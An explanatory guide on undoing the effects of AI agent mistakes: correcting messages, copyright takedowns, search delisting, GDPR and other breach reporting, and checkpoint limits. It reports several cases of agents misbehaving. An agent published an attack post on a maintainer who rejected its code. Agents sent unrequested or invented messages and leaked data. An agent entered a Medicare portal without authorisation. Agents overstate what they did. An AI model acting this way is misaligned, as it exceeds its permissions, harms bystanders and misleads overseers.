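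Notices can be more dangerous than offers because they may take effect without anyone accepting them. In English law, for example, an employer who gives an employee notice of dismissal generally can't withdraw it unless the employee agrees. If an agent sends such a notice to the wrong person, the firm should explain the mistake immediately and ask the employee to confirm in writing that the job continues.

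### Unwanted messages from AI agents

In April 2025, users of Cursor, the coding tool later involved in the PocketOS deletion, complained that it logged them out when they switched computers. An AI support agent replied by email that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription, but no such policy existed. Users posted the reply online, and some cancelled their subscriptions before a co-founder, Michael Truell, corrected it on Reddit. By then, emailing a correction to the original recipients wouldn't have been enough, because most of the people who believed the policy was real had read about it on a forum.

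Some unwanted messages contain nothing to correct. On Christmas Day 2025, an agent in AI Village, a public experiment in which language models pursue open-ended goals, infuriated the programmer Rob Pike by sending him a thank-you email that nobody had asked for. An emailed apology would be another unwanted message, so the sensible remedy is to stop the agent from writing to strangers.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a staged test in which an agent refused to give someone a confidential detail from its owner's email, then disclosed it when asked to forward the whole message. A correction can't help with a leak like this, and the law may also require reporting it.

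In the most widely shared story of this kind, a Reddit user claimed in September 2026 that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from the user's connected Gmail account without being asked. A post with screenshots of the claim drew more than 8.2 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026). The story is also the least certain of its kind, because there was no independent evidence that the email was sent. The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT describing what it had done, but a chatbot can describe an action that never happened. The account's Sent folder or a log from Google would be much better evidence.

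## How much published content can be taken back?

A firm can delete a web page that its agent published, but any reader may have copied the page, and the firm has to ask other people to remove or hide the copies. It also usually has no list of readers to send a correction to, whereas it would know who received a wrong price by email.

Suppose a small publisher's AI agent puts a chapter of an unreleased cookbook on the firm's public website at 9:00. The page includes an internal note falsely claiming that Anna, a freelance cook in Paris, lost her contract for missing deadlines. At noon an employee restores the agent's files and conversation from an 8:45 checkpoint. The restore doesn't affect the web server, so the page stays online. By then a food blog has copied the whole page, and Google lists both versions. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages,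 has also saved the original.

| Measure | Basis | Who decides | Usual time | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the page | The firm controls its own site | The firm | Minutes | Every copy elsewhere |
| Send the blog's host a takedown notice | US copyright law | The host, or a court if someone sues | Days | Copies on other hosts and on readers' computers |
| Ask Google to drop an outdated result | Google's policy | Google | Days | Any copy that is still online |
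| Ask Google to delist a page from searches for Anna's name | EU data protection law | Google, then a regulator or court | Up to a month, or three for complex requests | The page, and results for other searches or outside the EU |
| Ask for removal from the Wayback Machine | Mostly the Internet Archive's policy | The Internet Archive | No fixed deadline | Copies in other archives |

The firm should save a private copy of the page and list the addresses where it appears, then delete the original. If the original stays up, people can keep copying it, and Google has no outdated result to remove.

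### Copyright notices and counter-notices

The food blog may take the chapter down if the firm asks. If the blog refuses, the firm can send a notice to the company that hosts it. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998, a host generally isn't liable for what its users copy if it promptly removes the material after a valid notice. Hosts therefore have a reason to remove the material first and let the two sides argue afterwards.

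GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* describes the procedure for code. GitHub checks that a notice is complete, but doesn't judge whether the claim is right. If the notice concerns only some files, GitHub gives the repository's owner about one business day to change them, because it can't disable single files. If the notice claims the whole repository, GitHub disables it without giving the owner that time. The owner can then send a counter-notice, and GitHub restores the repository after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright holder sues. The DMCA counts these as business days, so an owner who did nothing wrong can lose access for almost three weeks.

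A copyright notice protects the chapter but doesn't help Anna, because she didn't write the note about herself. US law also generally shields hosts from liability for users' defamatory posts, so an American host could leave the note up. But if the agent wrote the chapter, even the firm may have no copyright to enforce, because US copyright requires a human author.

### Delisting from search results

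Google removes a deleted page from its search results when its software next visits the address and finds nothing. Until then, the result can still show a few lines of the old text. Anyone can speed this up with Google's Refresh Outdated Content tool, which removes or updates a result if the page is gone or its text has changed. The tool would work for the firm's deleted page but not for the blog's copy, which is still live. The firm can also use Search Console to hide its own pages from results, usually within a day and for about six months.

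Anna has a stronger claim, because she lives in the EU. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in certain cases, for instance when an organisation has no legal ground for using it. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. An organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others using it that the person wants links and copies erased.

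The right to delisting comes from *Google Spain*, a 2014 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices about the auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. He had settled the debts long ago, but the notices still appeared when people searched for his name. The court ruled that Google may have to remove such links from search results for a person's name, even if the publisher lawfully keeps the page online. Google makes the first decision, weighing the person's privacy against the public's interest, and the person can then go to a data protection authority or a court. In 2022 the court added that Google must delist a page if the person supplies sufficient evidence that it is manifestly inaccurate. Anna wouldn't have to win a case against the blog first, so a letter renewing her contract might be enough evidence.

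In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice ruled that EU law requires delisting on Google's versions for all member states, but not worldwide. Google must also take measures that prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from finding the links through other versions. National authorities may still order worldwide delisting after weighing the rights involved. The case arose after CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined Google €100,000 for refusing to delist pages worldwide. A French court annulled the fine in 2020.

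A restaurant owner in New York who searches for Anna's name could therefore still find the blog, which matters a lot if Anna wants work abroad. Someone in Paris could also find it by searching for the recipe's title, since the delisting applies only to searches for her name. But a potential client in France would most likely search for her name, and that search would no longer lead to the accusation.

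### Web archives

The Internet Archive accepts removal requests by email and reviews each one. A request should give the address of the page and the period it covers. The Archive makes no promise about the result or how long it will take. If it agrees, the public can no longer open the saved copies, but the Archive may not have erased them.

The Internet Archive used to give site owners an easier way to hide their old pages. They could block crawlers in robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. In 2017 the Archive announced that it was moving away from this practice. Under the old practice, when a site closed and another company took over its address, the new owner's robots.txt could hide years of saved pages, including ones the original owner had wanted to keep.

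Deleting a page is safer than editing it if the firm is worried about archives. In September 2024 Google began linking from the information panel beside a search result to the Wayback Machine's saved versions of that page. If the firm removed Anna's note but left the page up, a reader could follow this link to a version that still contains the note. Some national libraries also save websites under legal deposit laws, and another archive, archive.today, has an anonymous operator who may not answer removal requests.

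### Datasets and trained models

Removing a page from the web doesn't remove it from datasets that already include it. Common Crawl publishes free collections of billions of web pages, which many AI developers have used for training. In November 2025 *The Atlantic* reported that Common Crawl's archive files appeared unchanged since 2016, although it had told publishers it was honouring their removal requests. Its director told the magazine that the file format didn't allow deletion.

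The Stack, a large dataset of public code, has a better system. Developers can ask to have their repositories left out, and BigCode, the project behind the dataset, then publishes a new version without them. Anyone who downloads the dataset must agree to switch to the newest version. A dataset's publisher can do little more, since it can't delete the old version from other people's machines, and models already trained on that version don't change.

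A developer can't simply delete the cookbook chapter from a trained model, because the model has no separate entry for it. Training adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time, and each number reflects many documents. The model may have learned almost nothing from a page that appeared once in its training data, or it may repeat passages that appeared on many sites. The dependable way to remove a page's influence is to retrain the model without that page, which is far too expensive to do for a single request.

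Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust a finished model so that it stops producing the unwanted material, but the model may still contain it. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After quantization, a routine step that stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, the share rose to 83%.

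Developers can also filter a chatbot's answers. In late 2024, ChatGPT cut off its replies whenever they were about to include certain names. One was Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom it had earlier invented an accusation. The filter stopped the false claim but also blocked true answers about Turley and anyone else with his name. The developer of an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves, can't impose a filter on copies already in use.

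Deleting a page at its source does help with chatbots that search the web before answering, because those answers depend on pages that are still online. This may matter more for Anna than training does, since a single page about a little-known person has a small effect on a model's training, but a chatbot that searches for her name may find the blog and repeat what it says.

### The Claude Code leak

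On March 31, 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code through the npm package registry. The release included a 59.8 MB source map, a file that connects a finished program to the code its developers wrote. Anyone who downloaded it could reconstruct about 512,000 lines of source code. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said no customer data or credentials were exposed. No agent caused the leak, but an agent that publishes packages could easily make the same mistake.

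Anthropic withdrew the release, but people had already copied the code to GitHub, so Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Anthropic targeted the repository nirholas/claude-code and claimed that most of its forks infringed to the same extent. GitHub then disabled the whole fork network, about 8,100 repositories.

GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains that disabling one repository over a copyright complaint used to disable all its forks automatically. GitHub ended this in 2014 because forks can differ a lot from the original. Since then, copyright holders have had to examine and name each fork they want disabled. As with requests to remove private information, there is an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories. GitHub may disable the entire network if the copyright holder has examined a representative number of forks and swears that all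 or most of them infringe.

Many of the disabled repositories contained none of the leaked code. Anthropic also has a public Claude Code repository that anyone can fork, and the leaked copy was apparently in the same fork network. One developer lost a fork in which he had only edited a skill, a set of instructions for the agent. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, said the company hadn't intended this. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed the notice to one repository and 96 forks (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). GitHub could then restore about 8,000 repositories, nearly 99% of the total.

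A quick check should have prevented the mistake. If only those 97 repositories held the leaked code, a random sample of ten from the network would have contained none of it 89% of the time, and would almost never have given reason to think that most of the forks infringed.

PiunikaWeb quotes the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, who called the takedowns abuse of the DMCA and said they weren't legal. The charge of abuse is easier to support than the charge of illegality, because the law penalises a false notice only if the sender knowingly misrepresents that the material infringes, and Anthropic's quick retraction suggests an honest mistake. Without the retraction, each developer would have had to send a counter-notice and wait 10 to 14 days.

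Such overreach can affect many people because one notice often covers many repositories. GitHub processed 2,661 copyright notices in 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories, according to figures Jenkins cites. That is an average of about 18 per notice.

Early press reports made the removal look more complete than it was. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed, but the corrected notice did not cover most of them. The network rule also doesn't cover a copy that someone uploads as a new repository instead of forking, and a notice to GitHub has no effect on other hosts or private machines.

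A developer, Sigrid Jin, also used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python overnight and published the result as Claw-Code. It gained 100,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and was still online when Jenkins wrote about it on April 30. Copyright protects the way a program is written, not what it does, so a rewrite is harder to remove than a direct copy. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code is probably a derivative work, which would normally need Anthropic's permission, but no court has tested this.

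Anthropic's copyright in Claude Code isn't certain either, because the tool reportedly wrote about 90% of its own code. Mondaq's *AI Code Leak Exposes the Fault Lines of Copyright* concludes that the code may still be protected, with significant caveats. But *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026), a guide from the law firm Venable, says that US copyright law does not protect source code created largely by AI. Protection probably depends on how much people shaped the code. A firm that lets an agent write its software should keep records of its employees' contributions, because it may need them to get a leaked copy removed.

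Removing every copy of the leaked files would not have erased what competitors had already learned from them. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the files gave competitors a clear picture of Anthropic's plans for Claude Code, including longer autonomous tasks and deeper memory.

### An agent's blog post about a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent published content itself. The agent, named MJ Rathbun, ran on the open-source agent software OpenClaw. It proposed a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change because the project had reserved that task for human contributors.

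The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping, and linked to it in a comment on the rejected proposal. In the comment, which Willison (2026) quotes in *12th February 2026*, the agent told Shambaugh, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The agent later apologized in a separate post, but the original stayed online. Someone who found the original through a search could easily have missed the apology.

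In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up, but left the agent running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* argues that the evidence points to a careless person who had directed the agent to write hyperbolic posts. Either way, the operator could have deleted the post.

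Shambaugh had few ways to remove the post himself. He had no copyright in it, and GitHub, which hosted the agent's blog, doesn't accept copyright notices for other kinds of complaint. A maintainer in the EU could have asked Google to delist the post from searches for their name, but it would have stayed online.

Restoring the agent to a checkpoint from before the rejection wouldn't have removed the post either, and the agent might have proposed the same change again and reacted the same way. Deleting the blog would still have left the post's opening lines online, because 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes them.

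Shambaugh answered the post in public. He spent hours the same day writing his own account, hoping that people who heard about the accusation would also find the truth. He writes that this has worked "for now", but that he was unusually well prepared. He already knew the author was an AI agent, and he had the time and skill to respond. Most people would find this much harder.

He also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record of what happened would remain. Removing an attack can hurt its target if they later need to prove it happened. The agent's account has since become inactive.

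Removing a page can also mislead readers. The news site Ars Technica published an article about the case with invented quotes, which its reporter had generated with AI and attributed to Shambaugh. The site then withdrew the article. Shambaugh asked it to restore the text and give the specific reason for the retraction, because a vague statement about standards could make readers doubt the events themselves. When many people have already read a page, a visible correction is often better than removal.

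### Do takedowns attract attention?

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued over an aerial photograph of her house, one of thousands in an online survey of the California coast. Before the lawsuit, people had downloaded the picture six times, twice for her lawyers. In the month after the case became known, more than 420,000 people visited the site. People now call this the Streisand effect. Similarly, the judgment that let Costeja González hide his old debts made them known around the world.

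These cases show that the effect is real, but not that it is common. Nobody writes about a takedown that goes unnoticed, so the well-known examples are nearly all failures. Research on censorship suggests that the effect depends largely on how much people already want the material. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that after China blocked Instagram in 2014, many Instagram users there installed software to get around the block and then used it to visit other forbidden sites. But in *Censored*, a 2018 book on the Chinese internet, Roberts argues that small obstacles put off most people, because few care enough about any one page to go looking for it.

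The leaked Claude Code files had spread across GitHub before the takedown notice arrived, so the takedown didn't cause the original interest. It did cause a second round of news because it affected innocent developers. The expectation of legal action also seems to have encouraged people to produce a rewrite that would be harder to remove. However, PiunikaWeb found that the leaked files had become harder to find after the takedown, which reduces casual copying but won't stop a determined competitor.

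People who look for removed material are also at risk. Trend Micro reported that within 24 hours of the leak, criminals had set up fake "leaked Claude Code" repositories that installed password-stealing software. This is a reason to take fake copies down quickly, even when the real code is already widespread.

A formal takedown notice has to identify the material it targets, so publishing the notice can lead readers to copies that are still online. GitHub publishes these notices with personal details removed, and puts a link to the notice where the content used to be. Google sends many of the copyright notices it receives to Lumen, a public research database.

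A private request is therefore the better first step for content that few people have seen. If the cookbook chapter had 40 visitors before the firm deleted it, an email to the food blog would probably get the blog's copy removed without anyone else noticing. If the blog refuses, the firm has to decide whether the chapter is worth a public dispute. Anna may be willing to risk one even if the firm isn't, since she could lose work for years because of the blog's copy.

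## When must personal data exposed by an agent be reported?

A backup can restore personal data that an agent deleted, but it can't undo a disclosure. If an agent deletes a firm's customer list and the firm restores it ten minutes later, the customers have probably lost nothing. If the agent emails the list to a stranger, the stranger still has it after the restore. The firm may then have to tell a regulator and the customers, and restoring its own systems doesn't end that duty.

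The restore can make the duty to report easier to miss, because the email becomes an orphaned effect and the firm may first hear about it from the stranger.

### What counts as a breach in the EU

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. An agent's mistake can therefore be a breach even if nobody attacked the firm.

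The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, distinguishes breaches of availability, integrity and confidentiality in its guidelines. A restore helps with breaches of availability and integrity, but not confidentiality.

| What the agent did | Kind of breach | What a restore achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the customer list | Availability | Brings the list back, if the backup is recent and complete |
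| Overwrote customers' addresses with wrong ones | Integrity | Corrects the records, but not the letters already sent to the wrong homes |
| Emailed the list to the wrong firm | Confidentiality | Nothing |

The Board's guidelines apply this to ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files. If the attackers copied nothing and the firm restores the files in good time, it generally doesn't need to report the breach. But a hospital that can't open its records for several hours may have to cancel operations, which puts patients at risk even if it later restores every record.

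### When do the 72 hours start?

Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to notify its data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The only exception is a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. These risks include identity theft, financial loss, discrimination and damage to someone's reputation.

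According to the Board, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The 72 hours start then, not when the agent sends the email. A vague suspicion doesn't start them, because the controller may take a short time to investigate. A log entry that nobody has read probably doesn't make a firm aware, but the Board expects controllers to have ways of detecting breaches, so a firm that never checks its agent's log has a weak excuse for reporting late.

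A firm also cannot wait until it has all the facts. The law allows it to report what it knows within 72 hours and send the rest later, and a firm that misses the deadline has to explain why. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the travel site Booking.com €475,000 for a late report. Criminals had tricked hotel staff into giving up their login details and reached the data of more than 4,000 customers. Booking.com learned of this on January 13, 2019 and reported it on February 7, 22 days after the deadline.

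### What the two notices contain

Article 34 also requires telling the people affected, but only if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them.

| | Notice to the authority (Article 33) | Notice to the people affected (Article 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Any risk, unless it is unlikely | A likely high risk |
| Deadline | Without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible | Without undue delay |
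| What happened | The nature of the breach, with the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records where possible | The nature of the breach, in clear and plain language |
| Contact | The data protection officer or another contact point | The same |
| Consequences | What is likely to follow | The same |
| Response | What the firm has done or proposes to do, including any steps to limit the harm | The same |

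A firm doesn't have to contact the people affected if it had encrypted the data so that outsiders can't read it, or if it has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely to materialise. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. The authority can order a firm to tell people if it disagrees with the firm's assessment.

The controller must also record the facts and effects of every breach, and what it did in response, even if it doesn't report the breach. Violating these duties can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

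Unlike a correction of a wrong price, a notice to customers should tell them how to protect themselves, such as by watching for fraudulent calls. If the file contained passwords or keys, the firm should also revoke them.

### A file on 300 customers

Suppose a heating company in Belgium asks its agent to send the week's boiler inspection schedule to a subcontractor. The agent picks the wrong firm from the address book, one with a similar name, and sends it the schedule. The attached file contains the names, home addresses, phone numbers and appointment times of 300 customers.

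- **Tuesday, 9:00.** The agent sends the email.
- **Tuesday, 10:00.** An employee notices that the agent has mixed up two appointments and restores an 8:45 checkpoint. The agent's conversation no longer shows the email.
- **Tuesday, 14:00.** The wrong firm phones to ask why it has received the file.
- **Tuesday, 14:30.** The employee finds the email in the gateway log, and the company is now certain that the breach happened.
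- **Wednesday, 11:00.** The wrong firm confirms in writing that one person opened the file, that nobody forwarded it, and that it has deleted every copy.

If the company has to notify the authority, it has until Friday at 14:30. To be safe, it could count from the phone call and aim for 14:00.

The confirmation lowers the risk to the customers, but it doesn't undo the breach. How much it lowers the risk depends on how far the company can trust the firm. In one of the Board's published examples, a faulty spreadsheet showed a human insurance agent the data of about two dozen customers who weren't his. He was bound by professional secrecy, reported the mistake and had to confirm the deletion in writing. The Board considers an internal record enough in that case. In another example, a public office accidentally emailed jobseekers a file with the names, addresses and social security numbers of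 more than 60,000 people, then asked the recipients to delete it. There the Board would require the office to notify both the authority and the people in the file.

The heating company's case is closer to the first. The file went to a single business, which reported the mistake itself, and the data isn't very sensitive, so keeping a record is probably enough. But the recipient has no duty of secrecy and no contract with the company, so a cautious company might report anyway. The answer could also change if the file had even one extra column of more sensitive data.

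| Extra column | Tell the authority? | Tell the customers? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Probably not | No |
| Codes for customers' key boxes | Yes | Yes, so that they can change the codes |
| Notes on illnesses, to show who needs heat most urgently | Yes | Probably not if the deletion is credible, otherwise yes |

If the confirmation hadn't arrived by Friday, the company would have had to decide without it. Reporting would have been the better choice. The company could have added the confirmation later, and according to the Board's guidelines, there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

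If the company decides not to report, it should record its reasons and store them with the log entry and the written confirmation, somewhere a rollback can't erase them.

### Has the EU relaxed these rules?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. Its AI part, which postpones deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*. As of early December 2026, the part that would change the GDPR is still a proposal.

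The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that talks can't begin until the European Parliament has a position too. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament's position in February. Until the two sides agree on a final text and it takes effect, firms have to follow the current rules.

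The proposal would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and raise the threshold, so that a firm would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to result in a high risk. Cornelißen reports that the October position keeps both changes. Under an earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), firms would still have to document every breach. The Board would draft a common reporting form and a list of circumstances that usually mean a high risk. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states want firms to report through national entry points instead of the single EU portal that the Commission had proposed.

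The extra day would probably matter little. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) welcomes it but points out that first reports are brief anyway, because firms need longer than the deadline allows to gather the details. The higher threshold would make more difference. If the heating company's file had included notes on illnesses, the company would have to report the breach under current rules. Under the proposal, it might not have to tell anyone if the deletion was credible.

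This would spare firms and authorities a lot of paperwork on minor cases, and the EU's data protection bodies support both changes, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. But the authority would have fewer chances to check a firm's judgement. If a firm wrongly classed a breach as less than high risk, often nobody else would know about it.

### The same mistake under US and Australian law

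The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers most health providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them, and each state has its own breach law. Australia's national scheme covers government agencies, businesses with a turnover above A$3 million and some smaller ones. The laws differ in how much weight they give to prompt action after the mistake.

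| Law | When an organisation must tell people | Deadline | Effect of a credible deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A high risk is likely | Without undue delay | Lowers the risk, but the breach stays on record |
| HIPAA | Always, unless the organisation can show a low probability that the breach compromised the data | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery | Counts as one of at least four factors |
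| New York | An outsider gained access to certain kinds of data | 30 days from discovery | Can support an exception for accidental disclosures |
| Australia | Serious harm is likely | As soon as practicable, after an assessment that should take at most 30 days | Can mean that no reportable breach ever occurred |

Under HIPAA, an improper disclosure is presumed to be a reportable breach. To rebut this presumption, a clinic has to weigh at least four things: how sensitive and identifiable the data is, who received it, whether anyone actually viewed it, and how far the clinic has reduced the risk. If a clinic's agent sent 300 patients' files to another clinic, a written confirmation of deletion might be enough to do so, because the recipient has its own duty to protect patient data. The US health department has said that assurances from such recipients may deserve more trust than assurances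 from others.

If the confirmation isn't enough, the clinic has 60 days to write to the patients. If fewer than 500 people are affected, the clinic can wait until after the end of the year to report the breach to the health department. If 500 or more are affected, it must report within the same 60 days, and it must also inform the media if more than 500 of them live in one state.

New York's law wouldn't cover the heating company's file. It protects names and other personal details only in combination with certain items, such as a social security number, a bank account number or medical information. It also covers email addresses together with their passwords. An organisation that discloses such data by accident doesn't have to tell the people affected if it reasonably concludes that misuse or financial harm is unlikely. It must put that conclusion in writing and keep it for five years. If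 more than 500 New Yorkers are affected, it must also send the written conclusion to the state's attorney general within ten days.

This exception applies to disclosures by "persons authorized to access" the data, which raises the same question about software as the rules on unauthorised payments. A firm shouldn't rely on the exception for an agent's mistake without legal advice.

Australia gives the most credit for acting quickly. If an organisation acts before any serious harm occurs, and its action makes serious harm unlikely, the law treats the event as never having been a reportable breach. The Australian privacy regulator's guidance gives an example much like the heating company's case, in which an organisation sends a data file to the wrong recipient. The recipient is a trusted business partner who hasn't opened the file and confirms that they have permanently deleted it, and the organisation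 doesn't notify anyone. In the Belgian case one person did open the file, but serious harm from a list of boiler inspections still seems unlikely.

### Who reports when another company runs the agent?

Many businesses rent an agent from another company. Under the GDPR, a business that uses the agent on its own customers' data usually remains the controller. The provider that runs the agent on the business's behalf is a processor, and if it passes the data to an AI lab's model, the lab is usually another processor.

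A processor has to tell the controller about any breach without undue delay, and the controller decides whether the risk is large enough to matter. Their contract can let the processor notify the authority, but the controller remains responsible for the notice.

Some suppliers have no such duty. If the heating company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer never handles the customers' data and has nothing to report under the GDPR, even if a fault in the model caused the mistake. But a provider that uses the customers' data for its own purposes, such as training its next model, becomes a controller for that use and has to report breaches of its own copy.

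The PocketOS deletion involved a longer chain of companies. If the GDPR had applied, the car rental businesses would have been the controllers of their customers' bookings, PocketOS their processor, and Railway a further processor. Railway would have had to inform PocketOS, which would have had to inform the rental businesses. Each business would then have had to assess the risk to its own customers. Cursor might have had no duty to report if its systems never handled the bookings.

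A controller can also be penalized when its processor is slow to report a breach. According to the Board, a controller normally becomes aware of a breach when its processor tells it. But in 2020 the Irish authority fined Twitter's Irish company €450,000 after a delay by its US parent, which acted as its processor. The parent had identified a possible breach by January 3, 2019 but didn't tell the Irish company's data protection officer until January 7. The Irish company notified the authority the next day. The authority decided that the company should have known by January 3, because a controller has to make sure its reporting arrangements with a processor work. A business that rents an agent should therefore get a firm reporting deadline into the contract, such as 24 hours, and check that the provider has a working contact address.

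The other laws also divide reporting duties between organisations. A HIPAA contractor can take up to 60 days to tell the clinic about a breach, and the clinic then normally has its own 60 days. But if the contractor is legally the clinic's agent, meaning it works under the clinic's control, the clinic's 60 days start when the contractor discovers the breach. In New York, a company that keeps data for someone else must tell the owner immediately. In Australia, when two organisations hold the same data, one notification is enough, and they can decide between them who sends it.

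### An exposure inside Meta

In March 2026 The Information reported that one of Meta's in-house AI agents had caused an exposure of company and user data, and Meta confirmed the incident. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer used the agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. The employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours engineers had access to large amounts of data they had no permission to see. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data.

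Unauthorised access by a company's own staff can be a breach under the GDPR, even if no data leaves the company. If the access logs show that nobody opened the exposed data, the risk is low and an internal record may be enough.

The case is less clear-cut than a misdirected email because the agent didn't change any permissions itself. But a controller can't avoid its duty to report by pointing out that an employee took the last step on an agent's advice. Meta also ran the agent itself, so it had no outside provider to help find out what had happened.

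### OpenAI and Services Australia

An agent can also access data held by an organisation that does not know the agent exists. In June 2026, OpenAI's research team asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, is responsible for the portal.

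Most of this timeline comes from government emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The dates are Australian.

| Date | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 (June 18 in the US) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
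| September 11 | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discusses it at a press conference | 97 |

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The government also had no evidence of access to personal information when it went public, but its investigations were still under way (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

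On those facts, Australia's breach scheme required no notification, because it covers only personal information. Even if the agent had reached patient records, the duty to notify would have fallen on Services Australia, which held them. The scheme doesn't require an outsider whose agent has entered an organisation's systems to tell that organisation. Here the outsider knew first, so Services Australia could learn of the incident only if the outsider chose to tell it.

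The government expected more than the scheme required. Coker reports that Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised the delay and the use of a general mailbox. OpenAI said it had learned of the access only in August, while reviewing misaligned activity by its models. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. OpenAI also offered to brief the agency and supply evidence.

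The size of the review reasonably explains part of the first 54 days, though it also suggests that OpenAI wasn't watching the agent closely enough. It doesn't explain the next 29 days, when OpenAI already had a record of the incident. Anthropic began contacting three organisations within three days of finding that its models had entered their systems. If OpenAI's agent had reached patient records, the delay would have left patients unable to protect themselves for almost three months.

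OpenAI's choice of inbox is easier to defend, because the agency had set up that inbox for reports of security flaws. But OpenAI's email called the matter a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher might, even though its own agent had already used the flaw. OpenAI could sensibly have phoned the agency's head of security as well. The government was slow too. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and another eight days passed before it reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

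The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. An inquiry was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). That is a separate question from whether OpenAI had to report the incident. In early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures against rogue agents, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

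The government also plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. The gap in the current scheme would close if anyone whose agent entered a system without permission had to tell the system's owner promptly, whether or not the agent reached personal data.

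## Why does recovery look more complete than it is?

After restoring a checkpoint, people usually rely on the restore feature's confirmation and the agent's own report to decide whether the incident is over. Either can make the recovery look more complete than it is, because the confirmation covers only what the feature can restore, and agents often claim to have done more than they did.

### What the documentation promises

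Replit, an online service for building apps with an agent, makes the broadest promise of the four products compared here. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* and Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* each cover the promise and its limits on one page, while Anthropic spreads them over several pages. The Hermes manual covers only the limits that concern files.

| Product | Promise | Stated limit on outside systems | Where the limit appears |
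|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A "complete snapshot" of the app, including its database | A rollback changes the database only if the user selects it, and doesn't automatically restore the live one. Users should "consider the impact" on external integrations. | An information box well below the promise, and a list of best practices |
| Claude Code | Users can quickly undo changes | Actions on databases, APIs and deployments can't be checkpointed | A general overview page, but not the checkpoint page's list of limitations |
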